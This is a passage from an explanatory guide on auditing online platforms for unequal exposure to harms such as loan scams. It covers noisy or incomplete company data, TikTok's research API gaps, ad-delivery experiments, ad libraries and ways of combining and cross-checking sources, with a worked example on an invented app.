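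The noise is equally large whether the true count is a thousand or a million, so it distorts small groups' figures most. Suppose the video app adds the same noise to its counts of scam exposures in 1,000 similar districts. Each month the true count in each district is 1,200 for group A and 3,200 for group B. About 30 percent of group A's published counts would be negative, compared with 8 percent of group B's. The national result depends on how the auditor handles them:

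| Data and method | Group A's total | Group B's total | Disparity ratio per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 1.20 million | 3.20 million | 1.5 |
| One noisy national count per group | 1.20 million, ±0.004 million | 3.20 million, ±0.004 million | 1.5 |
| Noisy district counts, added up | 1.20 million, ±0.14 million | 3.20 million, ±0.14 million | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Noisy district counts, with negative ones set to zero | 1.61 million | 3.28 million | 2.0 |
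| Noisy counts below 2,000 hidden, with each gap filled by the average of the visible counts | 3.52 million | 4.29 million | 3.3 |

Setting negative counts to zero removes errors in one direction and keeps those in the other. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) warns against it for that reason. Hiding small counts has a similar effect. *SafeTab-P* (2025), which describes a method for the US census, explains that a group whose true count is below the threshold appears only if the noise pushes its count up. The visible counts for small groups are therefore too high on average.

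Early tests on US census data showed that noise can affect groups unevenly. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* compares death rates calculated with the older census method and with noisy population counts. Under the older method, the rate was 24 percent lower for Black residents of McCulloch County, Texas, and 21 percent higher for Hispanic residents of Clarke County, Virginia. White residents' rates hardly changed in either county. These are extreme examples, and *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* found that the Census Bureau's later settings reduced such biases considerably.

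Adding noise to counts can also be better for small groups than hiding their counts. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes two sets of figures on how often people in each country view Wikipedia pages. One gives rounded counts, but only for pages with more than 1,000 views from a country. The other adds noise and includes pages with as few as 90 views.

Noise, like hidden counts, is a reason to request national totals for each group instead of figures for small areas. Evans and King's *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* offers free software that corrects for the noise but widens the margins of error. *Access Denied* (2025) found that noisy totals usually allow accurate audits, but that audits can become unreliable with fewer than 1,000 records. It also found that synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, often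 hide disparities, so synthetic data alone are not a basis for an exposure audit.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

Accurate data can also mislead if the company changes its system while researchers are studying it. In autumn 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on an experiment with about 23,000 consenting Facebook users, according to Princeton University's public policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). For three months, some users saw posts in reverse chronological order and the others kept the usual algorithmic feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed, which suggested that Facebook's ranking protected people from misinformation.

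Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election to limit false stories about voter fraud. Using the Social Science One dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent from 3 November 2020 and stayed lower until March 2021. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed partly with an emergency version of the algorithm.

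The size of the distortion is uncertain. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop, and the drop applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have reduced the untrustworthy share by about 22 percent instead of 40.9 percent. But the drop began 40 days into the 91-day experiment, which suggests a figure between the two. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

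The study has a partial defence, because the original paper warned that a different ranking system might give different results. The random assignment also means that the comparison is still valid for the feeds people had during those months. But the warning did not tell readers that Meta had changed the ranking during the experiment. Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, who also worked on Meta's 2020 election research, have since joined the argument. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

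Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could deliberately improve its feed while it knew researchers were watching. An auditor should request weekly figures from several months before and after the main study period and look for sudden changes. The auditor should also request a dated list of changes to ranking and moderation. The EU's delegated regulation on data access makes such requests easier to justify because, as Annabell notes, its examples of data include the results of platforms' own experiments and logs of moderation changes.

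### Errors in TikTok's Research API

*Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025) compared figures from TikTok's research interface with those on TikTok's website. In data collected before July 2024, the interface regularly returned view counts that were too low by a factor of 100 or more. It also failed to return some public videos.

In *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2024) expected more than a million videos but received about 578,000. Missing videos are not always a fault, because according to TikTok's documentation, requests can fall short when people have deleted videos or made them private. A researcher using only the interface cannot tell a deleted video from one that TikTok has wrongly withheld.

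Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, found a way to separate the two. They took about 260,000 videos from volunteers' donated viewing histories and requested each one from the API. At first, 70,239 were missing. They then looked for the missing videos on TikTok's public website and repeated the requests in different ways.

| Result for the 70,239 missing videos | Share |
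|---|---|
| Later retrieved by repeating the request | 18% |
| Deleted or private | 36% |
| Public, but still not available through the interface | 46% |

Some of the videos in the first row were missing because of a fault in how the interface handled groups of requests. If one video in a group of 100 was no longer public, the interface sometimes also withheld others that were still public. The last row covers one in eight of all the donated videos, including videos from Canadian accounts, which TikTok's documentation excludes, and almost 10,000 advertisements. For the rest, about 21 percent of the missing videos, the researchers found no general explanation.

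The missing advertisements matter most for an exposure audit. If many of the video app's loan scams were paid ads and its interface left out ads, the auditor would greatly underestimate the harmful share of what users saw. The comparison between groups would also be wrong if fraudsters used ads to reach one group and ordinary videos to reach the other.

Coverage can also vary with who made the video. For *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, Bai and Gu (2026) collected 6,373 videos by 14 British and American comedians. The interface supplied transcripts for only about 10 percent of them, and more often for videos by American men. An auditor who used transcripts to detect harm would miss more of it in other people's videos. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but an auditor can easily check for it by counting missing values for each group.

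### Percentages that companies publish

Companies sometimes publish estimates without being asked. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

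These figures describe what users wrote, not what ChatGPT answered, so they don't measure harmful exposures. OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave the desired response in 91 percent of test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the result doesn't imply that 9 percent of the 1.2 million people received a bad answer.

OpenAI's 0.15 percent is a weekly figure, so the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning over a year could be anywhere from 0.15 percent, if they were the same people every week, to 7.8 percent, if they were different people each week. If the classifier wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the weekly figure. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly.

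OpenAI did not break its estimate down by age, country or language. If teenagers made up 10 percent of weekly users, their rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.5 percent without changing the overall 0.15 percent. An auditor could ask for the same estimate for each group, along with the classifier's error rates in each language and the share of flagged conversations in which ChatGPT gave unsafe answers.

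### What risk assessments disclose

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, along with an independent audit. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the assessments available at the start of December, when some companies had not yet published theirs. Child safety was the most prominent subject, and companies treated generative AI as a factor in many kinds of harm.

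None of the figures that Scott and Jahangir cite on these two subjects compares harmful exposures between groups. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 percent of them automatically. That figure doesn't show how many people saw the videos, and it is unclear whether it covers all the AI-generated videos on the platform. The independent audits don't compare exposures between groups either, because they check whether a company has met its legal duties. Pornhub's auditor, for example, rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors after it refused to verify ages across its site.

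An auditor can still search the assessments for risks to cite in a data request. Tech Policy Press, which published the review, has built a searchable library of the reports. Its search matches exact words, so an auditor should try several terms, such as "prevalence", "views" and "reach".

### Buying ads to see who receives them

Outsiders can get a partial view of who sees ads without requesting data from the platform. Anyone can buy an ad, and the platform reports how many people saw it, usually by age, gender and place. An auditor can run two ads at the same time, targeting the same audience with the same budget. If different groups see them, the likely cause is the platform's prediction of who will respond to each ad.

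In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues used this method on Facebook in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They aimed job ads at identical audiences, but in the most extreme cases the people who saw them were 85 percent women for supermarket cashier jobs, 90 percent men and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi company jobs.

Facebook's reports did not include race, so the researchers inferred it from location. Using North Carolina's voter records, which list race and address, they uploaded one list that combined Black voters from some areas with white voters from others, so Facebook's figures by area were also figures by race. They then swapped which areas each group came from and ran the ad again.

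Suppose the first run reaches 600 Black voters in the east and 400 white voters in the west. After the swap, the ad reaches 500 Black voters in the west and 500 white voters in the east. Black voters make up 60 percent of the first run's audience, partly because people in the east see the ad more often. Across both runs, they make up 1,100 of the 2,000 people reached, or 55 percent. This method avoids guessing anyone's race from a proxy label, but it works only where voters' race is on record.

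A skewed audience for a job ad is not necessarily unlawful, because people may differ in their qualifications. In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann therefore compared ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. For example, Domino's delivery drivers are mostly men, while Instacart's are mostly women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. In 2024, they reported that Meta showed ads for for-profit colleges to a higher proportion of Black users than comparable ads for public universities. That is close to an audit of harmful exposure, since some for-profit colleges have a record of misleading students.

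These audits measure how the platform delivers the auditor's own ads. An auditor studying loan scams cannot ethically run a scam ad, and a legitimate loan ad may reach different people. The reports also don't show how many harmful ads each person receives from other advertisers.

Meta changed its delivery system after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System repeatedly compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it, using estimates of race based on surnames and addresses. It then adjusts Meta's bids to make the two groups more alike. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of covered housing ads by sex, and for 81 percent by estimated race.

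The settlement counts how many times Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. Suppose a fifth of the eligible people belong to group A. If 100 members of A see an ad twice and 800 members of B see it once, A receives 200 of the 1,000 showings, which matches its share of eligible people, but makes up only 11 percent of the people who saw the ad.

Imana, Zeyu Shen and colleagues tested the system in 2025 by buying ads. It reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an ad for the same budget. The researchers also noted that the settlement allowed Meta to shrink a gap by showing housing ads to fewer people in the better-served group. An auditor who reports only the disparity ratio would miss this, so the audit should also include each group's rate.

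### Public ad libraries

Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep each ad they show in a public, searchable library until a year after it last appeared. Entries include the ad, the advertiser, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Meta's library also breaks down the reach of ads in the EU by age and gender. An auditor could use it to check whether older people make up a larger share of those reached by known loan scams than of users overall.

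The libraries have two serious limitations for this purpose. When a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, Article 39 requires the platform to delete the ad's content and the advertiser's name from the library, so the worst scams are the hardest to find there. The reach figures also cannot be added up to get the total number of people reached, because ten scam ads that each reached 1,000 people could have reached 10,000 different people or the same 1,000 people ten times.

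Some ad libraries have also been incomplete. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues note criticism that TikTok's was hard to use and lacked important information. In May 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's library broke the law, and that December it accepted the company's binding commitments to improve it. X was fined €120 million partly because of problems with its library.

### Checks to run on any supplied dataset

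Most of these checks need no special access, and an auditor can do them before comparing any groups.

1. Get the definitions in writing. The company should state what counts as a user and a view, which accounts it excluded, how much noise it added and which counts it hid.
2. Add up the groups and compare the result with totals that the company has published elsewhere.
3. Look for impossible or surprising values, such as more people exposed than users, a group with no cases at all, or a sudden change from one week to the next.
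4. Count missing values separately for each group.
5. Ask for the same figure in two ways, for instance as a national total and by district. If they differ by more than the noise can explain, one of them is wrong.
6. Look up accounts whose exposures the auditor already knows, such as sock puppets. The TikTok audit by Mosnar and colleagues found missing likes and follows this way.
7. Compare the data with donated records.

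In the last check, volunteers from each group share their own viewing records and let the auditor look up their accounts in the company's log. Suppose the volunteers' records list 1,000 videos shown to members of group A and 1,000 shown to members of group B, but the log contains 960 of the first and 800 of the second. Suppose also that the true rates are 0.60 scams per person a month in group A and 0.40 in group B, a ratio of 1.5. If scams go missing at the same rate as other videos, the log will show 0.58 and 0.32, a ratio of 1.8. Dividing these rates by the shares of videos captured, 0.96 and 0.80, restores the true figures.

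Scams may go missing more often than other videos, as the ads did on TikTok, so the auditor should also check the donors' scams separately. Even a few donors can reveal a large fault. If a log omitted half of all users, as Facebook's dataset did in the United States, five randomly chosen donors would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one missing user. Smaller faults take more donors to detect, and even if 60 donors all appear in the log, up to 5 percent of users could still be missing.

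The donated records must also come from a different source than the company's data. An export that users download may draw on the same log as the file the auditor receives, in which case the two would match even if the log were wrong. Records from browser extensions or screen captures avoid this problem.

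## Combining the methods in one audit

An auditor can use donated records to test a company's log or to supply a figure that the company withholds. Combining these records with sock puppets, platform counts and complaints can answer questions that no single source can. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, a guide to audits under the Digital Services Act, recommend mixing audit types because each has different limits.

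The video app example shows how the methods work together. The app and its figures are invented, so we can compare the results with the true disparity ratio of 1.5, meaning group A has 1.5 times as many scams per person as group B.

### Fixing the question in advance

The auditor first writes down one question: over the same three months, how many loan scams a month does the app show the average member of group A, compared with the average member of group B? This sets the harm, the period and the denominator (per person). The auditor also writes a definition of "loan scam" and counts a video as shown if it appears on the screen, even if the user skips it.

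The auditor then lists the assumptions before collecting any data. Otherwise it is tempting to choose the ones that give a clear answer.

| Figure | Source | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Usage in each group | Viewing records from donors who state their ethnicity | After weighting, donors watch about as much as other members of their group |
| Ratio of harmful shares | Sock puppets, weighted by how the donors behave | The app treats a puppet as it would treat a person with the same habits |
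| The same ratio, measured again | The platform's counts for each group | The platform's labels miss scams about equally often in both groups |
| Ratio of reporting rates | Complaints about a scam that the app mistakenly sent to everyone | The groups' reporting rates differ by the same factor for other scams |

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) gives an example of such a plan. The study covered three topics and three outcomes, and its researchers chose all nine comparisons, the estimation methods and the correction for multiple testing before running any tests. They reported every comparison and every departure from the plan. They argue that an outside audit can bound the possible size of an effect but cannot show what a platform intended.

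### From three ranges to one ratio

Donated records put usage at 500 to 650 videos a month in group A and 180 to 220 in group B. The sock puppets, weighted by the donors' behaviour, put the ratio of harmful shares, A to B, at 0.4 to 0.7. The calculation is:

*Disparity ratio per person = (A's usage ÷ B's usage) × ratio of harmful shares*

The lowest possible value is 500 ÷ 220 × 0.4 = 0.91, and the highest is 650 ÷ 180 × 0.7 = 2.53. Members of group A could therefore see anywhere from 9 percent fewer scams than members of group B to about 2.5 times as many.

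Members of group A receive at least 500 ÷ 220 = 2.27 times as many videos, so they are worse off if the percentage of their videos that are scams is more than 0.44 times the other group's. To settle the matter, the auditor asks the platform for the percentage of each group's videos that were scams. This is a smaller request than asking for usage figures, which the company might call a trade secret.

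Suppose the ratio from the platform's table is between 0.45 and 0.55, after allowing for scams its labels miss and users it assigns to the wrong group. The disparity ratio is then at least 500 ÷ 220 × 0.45 = 1.02 and at most 650 ÷ 180 × 0.55 = 1.99. Group A is therefore worse off by between 2 and 99 percent.

The lower end of the range barely supports that conclusion. If group A's true usage were 480 videos instead of at least 500, the ratio could be as low as 0.98. Along with the result, the auditor should publish the usage level at which the conclusion would fail, because critics will want to know how far off the donors' data would have to be.

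### Why multiplying the extremes is cautious

The ratio can fall to 0.91 only if group A's usage is at the bottom of its range, group B's is at the top, and the ratio of harmful shares is at the bottom. If the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals with independent errors, the chance that all three figures are at least that unfavourable is about 1 in 64,000. In that case, multiplying the extremes gives a range that would contain the true ratio about 99.8 percent of the time.

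A joint statistical model estimates all the figures together, so it gives little weight to combinations in which every figure is far off at once. In a simple version, the auditor describes each range by a central value and a factor, dividing the value by the factor to get the lower end and multiplying to get the upper end.

| Figure | Central value | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's usage | 570 | 1.14 |
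| Group B's usage | 199 | 1.11 |
| Ratio of harmful shares, from sock puppets | 0.53 | 1.32 |
| Disparity ratio per person | 1.52 | 1.38 |

The central disparity ratio is 570 ÷ 199 × 0.53. The factors combine through their logarithms:

*Combined factor = exp √(ln² 1.14 + ln² 1.11 + ln² 1.32) = 1.38*

The model's 95 percent interval therefore runs from 1.52 ÷ 1.38 to 1.52 × 1.38.

| Source for the ratio of harmful shares | Multiplying the extremes | Joint model with unrelated errors |
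|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | 0.91 to 2.53 | 1.10 to 2.10 |
| Platform table | 1.02 to 1.99 | 1.17 to 1.73 |

With the joint model, the auditor could conclude without the platform's help that group A is worse off. But the errors may well be correlated, because the usage figures and the weights for the puppets come from the same donors. If members of group A who search for loans watch a lot and tend to refuse to donate, the audit will underestimate both the group's usage and its harmful share. If all three errors tend to push the ratio in the same direction, with a correlation above about 0.43, the model's interval would include 1 again.

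The model also treats every range as if it reflected only sampling error, which is wrong for any part of the usage range that the auditor added to allow for people who refused to donate. A fuller model can use each donor's and each puppet's records, include the classifier's error rates, and allow errors from the same donors to be correlated, but it needs further assumptions. It makes sense to publish both ranges, and to say so if the direction of the disparity depends on the model.

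### Complaints as a check

Group A sends 0.3 times as many scam reports per user as group B. If the true disparity ratio is between 1.02 and 1.99, members of group B must be between 3.4 (1.02 ÷ 0.3) and 6.6 (1.99 ÷ 0.3) times as likely as members of group A to report a scam they receive. The auditor can compare this range with separate evidence about reporting rates.

Suppose the complaints about the scam that went to everyone suggest that group B reports 3 to 5 times as readily. The ranges overlap, so the complaints are consistent with the estimate. If group B reported at most twice as readily, the complaints would imply a disparity ratio of at most 0.6, and at least one assumption in the audit would be wrong.

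The auditor could also use the complaints to narrow the estimate. A reporting ratio of 3 to 5 implies a disparity of 0.9 to 1.5, which would lower the upper end from 1.99 to 1.5. But that assumes people report all loan scams the way they reported one unusual mistake, so it is safer to use the complaints only as a check.

Few published figures connect harm with reports. One is in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023), a collection from a former consultant who helped develop Instagram's surveys of bad experiences. In a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, Bejar wrote that 51 percent of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days, that 1 percent of those people reported it, and that Instagram took down the content in 2 percent of the reported cases. An auditor who counted only removals would see about one in 5,000 of the people affected.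 The email gives no reporting rates by age or ethnicity, so auditors can't use it to correct a comparison between groups.

### When two sources disagree

Published audits that used two or more sources often found that the sources disagreed. Most of these disagreements had ordinary explanations, and four of those explanations are worth checking before concluding that a source is wrong.

In 2021, Facebook published a list of the 20 web domains seen by the largest number of American users in their feeds. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) compared it with records from 1,315 volunteers, whose feeds the news organisation captured two or three times a day. When its journalists ranked domains by how many people saw them, as Facebook had, the lists were similar. All of Facebook's domains except PayPal were among the volunteers' top 39. People may have shared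 PayPal links mostly in private posts, which the volunteers' records omitted.

The ranking changed a lot when the journalists counted how often each domain appeared. The conservative site The Daily Wire rose 135 places to ninth, and Western Journal rose 196 places to thirteenth. A small audience saw these sites repeatedly. Facebook did not dispute the analysis, and said its report was meant to show what the most people see. The Markup called the agreement between the two lists very strong, but the rank correlation was 0.41 and covered only 20 domains, so "moderate" would be fairer.

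The choice of denominator can reverse a result. In the Twitter simulation described in *Auditing the audits*, 9.7 percent fewer far-left users saw any post by members of parliament from the far-left party LFI when feeds were ranked by engagement rather than chronologically. But such posts appeared 34.4 percent more often in far-left users' feeds, because ranking concentrated them on fewer people.

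The denominator in a survey table can also change without warning. Bejar told Zuckerberg that 24.4 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week. But the survey asked for age only after people reported a bad experience, so the figure left out everyone who hadn't. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* gives the corrected share as 13 percent. The two figures are consistent if 53 percent of that age group had a bad experience, which is close to the 51 percent of all users who did.

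**Different definitions of harm.** In March 2026, a Meta data scientist told a New Mexico jury that content banned under the company's rules makes up 0.35 percent of what teenagers see on Instagram (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram*). That figure seems hard to reconcile with one young teenager in eight receiving an unwanted sexual advance within a week.

Part of the gap again comes from the denominator. At 0.35 percent, a teenager who sees 100 posts a day would see two or three banned ones a week. The rest may come from the definition of harm. According to slides from the 2021 survey, in a court exhibit supplied by the Molly Rose Foundation (2024), an older Meta survey focused on experiences that break the company's rules, while the newer one also covered other bad experiences. In his email, Bejar gave the example of someone who commented "Get back to the kitchen"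 on a girl's post about cars. The comment upset her but was far from breaking any rule. Earlier research at Facebook found that users rated borderline content as harmful as content that broke the rules.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). People do misremember dates, so Meta's researchers included the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" in their older survey to stop people from counting earlier experiences as recent ones. Bejar notes that the two surveys gave similar figures, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both relied on memory and could share the same error.

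According to Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, the jury found that Meta had harmed children's mental health and broken state consumer protection law. The jurors did not have to decide which measure of harm was right. An auditor shouldn't choose between them either, because the view-based figure measures how well Meta enforces its rules, while the survey records what users say happened to them.

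Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, compared the donated histories of 220 TikTok users with the feeds of five automated accounts. They counted a video as personalised if it matched the user's earlier activity, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. At least 50 percent of the videos shown to real users met this test, compared with 31 percent for the automated accounts. When the researchers shuffled videos between users at random, 20 percent still matched. Subtracting these chance matches leaves about 30 percent for real users and 11 percent for the automated accounts.

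The researchers expected this gap, because their accounts watched, skipped and liked videos at random. In an exposure audit, a puppet without consistent interests may therefore receive far less personalised harm than a person would. Meßmer and Degeling warn that some recommender systems might also detect puppets and treat them differently, which could widen the gap.

Vombatkere and colleagues also concluded that likes and follows drive personalisation most, and saw this as confirming the earlier puppet audit by Boeker and Urman. The agreement is partly a result of how they defined a personalised video. Their definition uses likes and follows, so people who like and follow more will have more videos that count as personalised.

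Bekavac and Mayer saved TikTok posts from July to November 2024 but did not query the official interface until March to June 2025, so posts had months to disappear. For Instagram, the gap between the end of collection and the first queries could have been as short as a few days. The coverage rates, 75 percent for TikTok and 50 percent for Instagram, are therefore not directly comparable.

If two sources still disagree after the auditor has converted them to the same denominator, period, definition and behaviour, at least one assumption behind them is false, and averaging them would hide this. If donated records put the disparity ratio at 1.4 to 1.8 and a platform table puts it at 0.7 to 0.9, the midpoint of about 1.2 lies outside both ranges. The auditor should publish both estimates and run a test that can help show which is wrong, such as looking up the donors' accounts in the platform's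 log.

Joining the data sources can also introduce errors. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars, matched the names in the answers to a complete list of local venues. At first, venues listed with outside data providers seemed more likely to appear, with an odds ratio of 1.70. But matching errors were more common among venues without such a listing. After the researchers corrected the matching, using the same underlying data, the ratio was 0.84 and no longer significant. An audit that links complaints to accounts, or donated videos to platform records, could go wrong in the same way if matching fails more often for one group's names or language.

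### Questions for judging someone else's audit

A reader can detect many faults without repeating the work. Some need closer attention because the headline figure gives no hint of them.

An average can hide opposite effects, as seems to have happened in the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues. For left-leaning posts, seven effects for individual personas were significant, but no average effect was. The audit used only new accounts, so X may respond differently to established users.

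A company can also lower an audit's harm score without reducing harm, as *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) demonstrates with synthetic data. Suppose a classifier scores an openly worded loan scam 0.9 and the same scam with a milder caption 0.3. If the app recommends the milder version instead, the app's harm score falls by two-thirds, but people see just as many scams. The paper gives no evidence that a real platform has gamed a score this way. It proposes grouping versions of the same harmful item in advance and giving each the highest score in its group, which works only for versions the auditor has grouped.

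| Question | Fault it detects |
|---|---|
| Is each figure per output, per person or a total? | A low share per output that hides a high risk per person |
| Does each group's percentage cover the whole group? | Survey questions that only some members answered |
| Who defined the harm, and did reviewers know which group received the output? | Harms that company rules leave out, and biased labelling |
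| How did the auditor assign people to groups, and are the errors related to exposure? | Disparities that wrong labels create, hide or reverse |
| Does usage come from logs or from memory? | Groups that misjudge their screen time differently |
| Who refused, dropped out or lost an account, in each group? | Selection bias |
| Did identical accounts run at the same time? | Chance differences that look like unequal treatment |
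| How do the puppets' habits compare with real users'? | Exposure that few real people would have |
| How many people or accounts support each figure? | False precision from many videos seen by few accounts |
| Did the auditor fix the comparisons in advance and report all of them? | Selected chance findings |
| Do the results hold within smaller groups? | Opposite effects that cancel out |
| How often did matching between sources fail, in each group? | Associations that come from matching errors |
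| Did the system change during the study? | Findings about a temporary version |
| Could the company improve the score without reducing the harm? | A measure that the company can manipulate |
| If the audit found no cases, does it give an upper limit? | A small sample presented as proof of safety |
| Which missing figure could reverse the conclusion, and who holds it? | A conclusion that depends on one untested assumption |
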